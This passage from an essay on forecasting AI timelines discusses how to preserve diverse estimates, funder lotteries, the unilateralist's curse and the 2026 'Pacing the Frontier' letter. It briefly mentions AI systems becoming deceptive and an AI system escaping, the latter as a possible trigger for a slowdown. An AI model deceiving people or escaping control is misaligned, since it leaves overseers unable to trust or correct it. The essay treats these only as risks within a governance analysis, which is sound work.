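The easiest remedy is to collect private estimates before people talk, because in the guessing experiments, seeing other people's answers narrowed the range and made people more confident. Wu and O'Connor describe a larger-scale use of this idea in the Event Horizon Telescope project, where four teams worked in isolation to produce an image of a black hole. Each team used a different method and tested it on practice data before they met to compare results. Because the images were similar, the teams could be more confident that they hadn't spread a mistake from one to another.

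A forecasting group could do this with models of AI progress. Two or three teams would build their own models from the same data, without contacting each other, and compare them on a date set in advance. This takes more work than asking for a number, but it can reveal errors in the reasoning as well as copied conclusions.

Wu and O'Connor reject permanent, general limits on communication as a way to preserve variety, although Kevin Zollman's models seemed to favour limiting it. Such limits would mean holding fewer conferences or publishing more slowly, and would risk the delays and lasting disagreement that appeared in the simulations. They also advise against encouraging stubbornness or confirmation bias, the habit of paying more attention to evidence that fits what one already thinks. Mild versions of both help in simulations, but nobody knows how to keep them mild in real people, and stubborn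 scientists can damage public trust. Ignoring colleagues from marginalised groups can also preserve variety in a model, but it is unjust, and those who do it learn less.

Wu and O'Connor's preferred remedy is for funders to coordinate. Funders would give most of the money to the most promising approaches and smaller amounts to less promising ones, with more for exploration when getting the right answer matters more than getting an answer quickly. Each scientist can keep working on one approach, as long as someone is working on the unpopular ones. Because laboratories can't easily change direction, Wu and O'Connor suggest long-term grants for those that stay with a neglected approach. They also think researchers in these laboratories deserve some compensation for the greater risk of ending up with no discovery of their own.

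If funders can't agree on which approaches are neglected or promising, a weighted lottery can help spread money among them. A funder rejects the weak proposals, perhaps accepts the very best, and draws lots among the rest, with better odds for the approaches it prefers. Suppose 20 proposals remain, 16 for quick projects and four for slow ones, and the funder can afford five. A panel that prefers quick projects will probably pick five quick ones if it chooses without a lottery. If each quick project instead gets two tickets and each slow one gets one, there is a 49% chance that at least one slow project wins. If three funders separately run the same lottery, the chance that at least one of them backs a slow project is about 87%.

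No trial in AI safety supports these proposals. They come from simulations and from reasoning about how science works, and Wu and O'Connor call their discussion tentative.

Wu and O'Connor also propose rules that would make companies share research, perhaps after a delay so that they still have a reason to pay for it. Businesses carry out 75% of research and development in the US. In one model, a small group of scientists read everyone else's results but kept their own secret. The secretive group formed true beliefs more often, while the people who shared their results could get stuck with the worse theory. The proposal matters for AI because AI companies know things about unreleased models that outside forecasters don't, such as how much those models speed up the companies' own research. Publishing such measurements regularly would improve everyone's timelines, though companies would have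 good reasons to withhold details that helped people build dangerous systems.

### Prizes and rival organisations

A funder can also pay people to challenge its views. In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran its AI Worldviews Contest for essays that might change its views on when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It awarded $225,000 across six essays. One argued that financial markets weren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and another that human evolution gives no evidence for a sudden, dangerous jump in AI abilities. Others argued that AI is unlikely to become deceptive by default and that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.

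Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that the money went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk therefore looks broadly accurate, but that doesn't prove bias. People who already worried about AI had been publishing their arguments for years, so the arguments that were new to the judges may have been mostly reassuring. The judges also said they didn't endorse every conclusion in the winning essays, and that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

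The contest circulated clear statements of minority views, but a list of winners can't show whether any judge changed their mind or whether grants changed. In a better version, judges would publish their probabilities before and after reading the entries. The funder could also offer equal prizes for the best arguments in each direction and ask at least one outsider to help judge each set of entries. Otherwise, entrants may choose disagreements they expect the funder to enjoy.

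Organisations built on different assumptions can protect a minority view for longer than a prize can. Staff who share an assumption don't have to defend it at every meeting, and they can hire people with the skills it requires. Wu and O'Connor cite an argument that separate academic disciplines protect different methods from people's tendency to conform. AI safety has some of this variety, but much of it is fragile. In the 2025 count, provably safe AI and brain-like AI each had only one person, too few if an agenda needs a group to make progress.

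Separate organisations can also turn into separate camps. To prevent this, their funders could require them to publish failures and to say in advance what would make them drop a research agenda. Wu and O'Connor note that some fields already have too much variety. For example, there is no need to fund more disagreement about whether people are warming the climate. If evidence settles a question about AI, funders should let the losing side shrink.

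### When the most optimistic person decides

A spread of beliefs is dangerous when any one person can take a step that nobody can reverse. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Everyone involved may be careful and well-meaning, but the step happens if just one of them overestimates its value.

Suppose five companies could each publish the full workings of a powerful AI model, and publication couldn't be undone. Publishing would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each company estimates the value with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single company would mistakenly publish 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five would do so is 1 − 0.841⁵, or about 58%.

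| Who decides | Chance that someone publishes |
|---|---|
| One company | 16% |
| Any one of five companies | 58% |
| Any one of ten companies | 82% |
| A majority of five companies | 3% |
| The average of five companies' estimates | 1% |

More disagreement makes things worse. If the standard deviation of each company's error is 2 instead of 1, the chance that at least one of the five publishes rises from 58% to 84%. Independent errors are useful when estimates are averaged, but they are harmful here because each company is another chance for someone to be too optimistic. If all five made the same error, the chance would be only 16% with a standard deviation of 1.

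Bostrom and his co-authors argue that people in this position should lean towards what the group would choose, for example by sharing their reasons, deferring to the group's judgement or voting. This doesn't mean always refusing to act, because a rule that lets any member veto a step leaves the decision to the most pessimistic one. If publishing were good, with a value of +1, and any one of the five companies could block it, the same arithmetic gives a 58% chance that at least one would.

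Competition can produce the same result for another reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies that think a slowdown may become necessary but can't risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. Companies could be in that position even if they agreed exactly on the danger. Sharing estimates helps with the unilateralist's curse, but slowing a race also requires a way to check that the others have slowed down.

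### When officials choose their forecast

A wide range of estimates also lets officials choose an expert forecast that suits their policy. An official who wants to subsidise data centres can cite a forecast of an automated coder in 2028, and one who wants to postpone a law can cite the survey estimate of 2098 for automating every occupation. Asking each official what they would do if the other date were right would make it harder to use forecasts this way.

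Companies can exploit disagreement. Wu and O'Connor recall that the tobacco industry paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. True findings about another cause were enough to keep the argument going. An AI company could likewise fund honest researchers who expect slow progress if it wanted to avoid regulation, or fast progress if it wanted public money.

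Governments may also wait for the experts to agree. Ord thinks the uncertainty about timelines is unlikely to go away until transformative AI is almost here. If a government waits for agreement and then needs three years to set up an inspectorate, but forecasters agree only one year before it is needed, the inspectorate will be two years late.

### Acting together without agreeing on dates

People with very different timelines can still support the same decision if it's worth making on all of their estimates. Suppose that building the tools for a coordinated slowdown costs 1 unit, and having them is worth 20 if a slowdown becomes necessary in the next ten years. Anyone who puts the chance of that above 5% should want the tools, so someone who says 10% and someone who says 60% can agree to build them. Now suppose that slowing down immediately costs 10 units and is also worth 20 if it proves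 necessary. The threshold is then 50%, and the same two people disagree about whether to slow down.

This may explain the success of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that employees of leading AI companies published in July 2026. The letter called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI development deliberately, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down now. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

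The signers agreed that there is a real risk of AI abilities growing faster than people can understand or control them, that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down, and that the tools to coordinate don't yet exist. The statement has no timeline. Its closest claim is that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

In personal comments, the signers differ about how soon they might need these tools. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he doesn't know "whether or when" it may be necessary to slow AI down. His colleague Jason Wolfe thought the tools might never be needed, but called the work urgent because many experts consider an explosive acceleration plausible within two years. Meta's Shengjia Zhao wrote that leading laboratories are very close to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

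They differ even more about what to do. In The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google calls deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but says he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

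We can't tell from these comments how the signers' timelines are distributed, because nobody asked them all for a date. After an earlier letter in 2023 called for an actual pause, Struckman and Kupiec interviewed some of its early signers about their motives for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Interviewing the 2026 signers in the same way, and asking each for a median year and an 80% interval, would show how much people can disagree about timelines and still cooperate like this. The signers are also a small and unrepresentative group. They made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to one tally that Mowshowitz quotes, which used LinkedIn staff numbers.

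Broad wording helped to get those signatures, but Nate Soares of MIRI complained that "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures or the end of humanity, depending on the reader. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. That is a good reason to be vague about why people want a brake, but they will still have to agree on when to use it.

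That disagreement already exists among people who favour pacing. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (December 2026), Lifland welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but disagreed with much of it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. It seems to Lifland that Amodei thinks a slowdown within the US would be enough.

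Both plans would need ways to check what AI companies are doing, so the two men can support building those without resolving their other disagreements. They could also agree in advance on events that would trigger a slowdown, such as AI research speeding up by a specified amount or another AI system escaping. Someone who expects such an event in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2040 can sign the same agreement, since neither has to say when it will happen.
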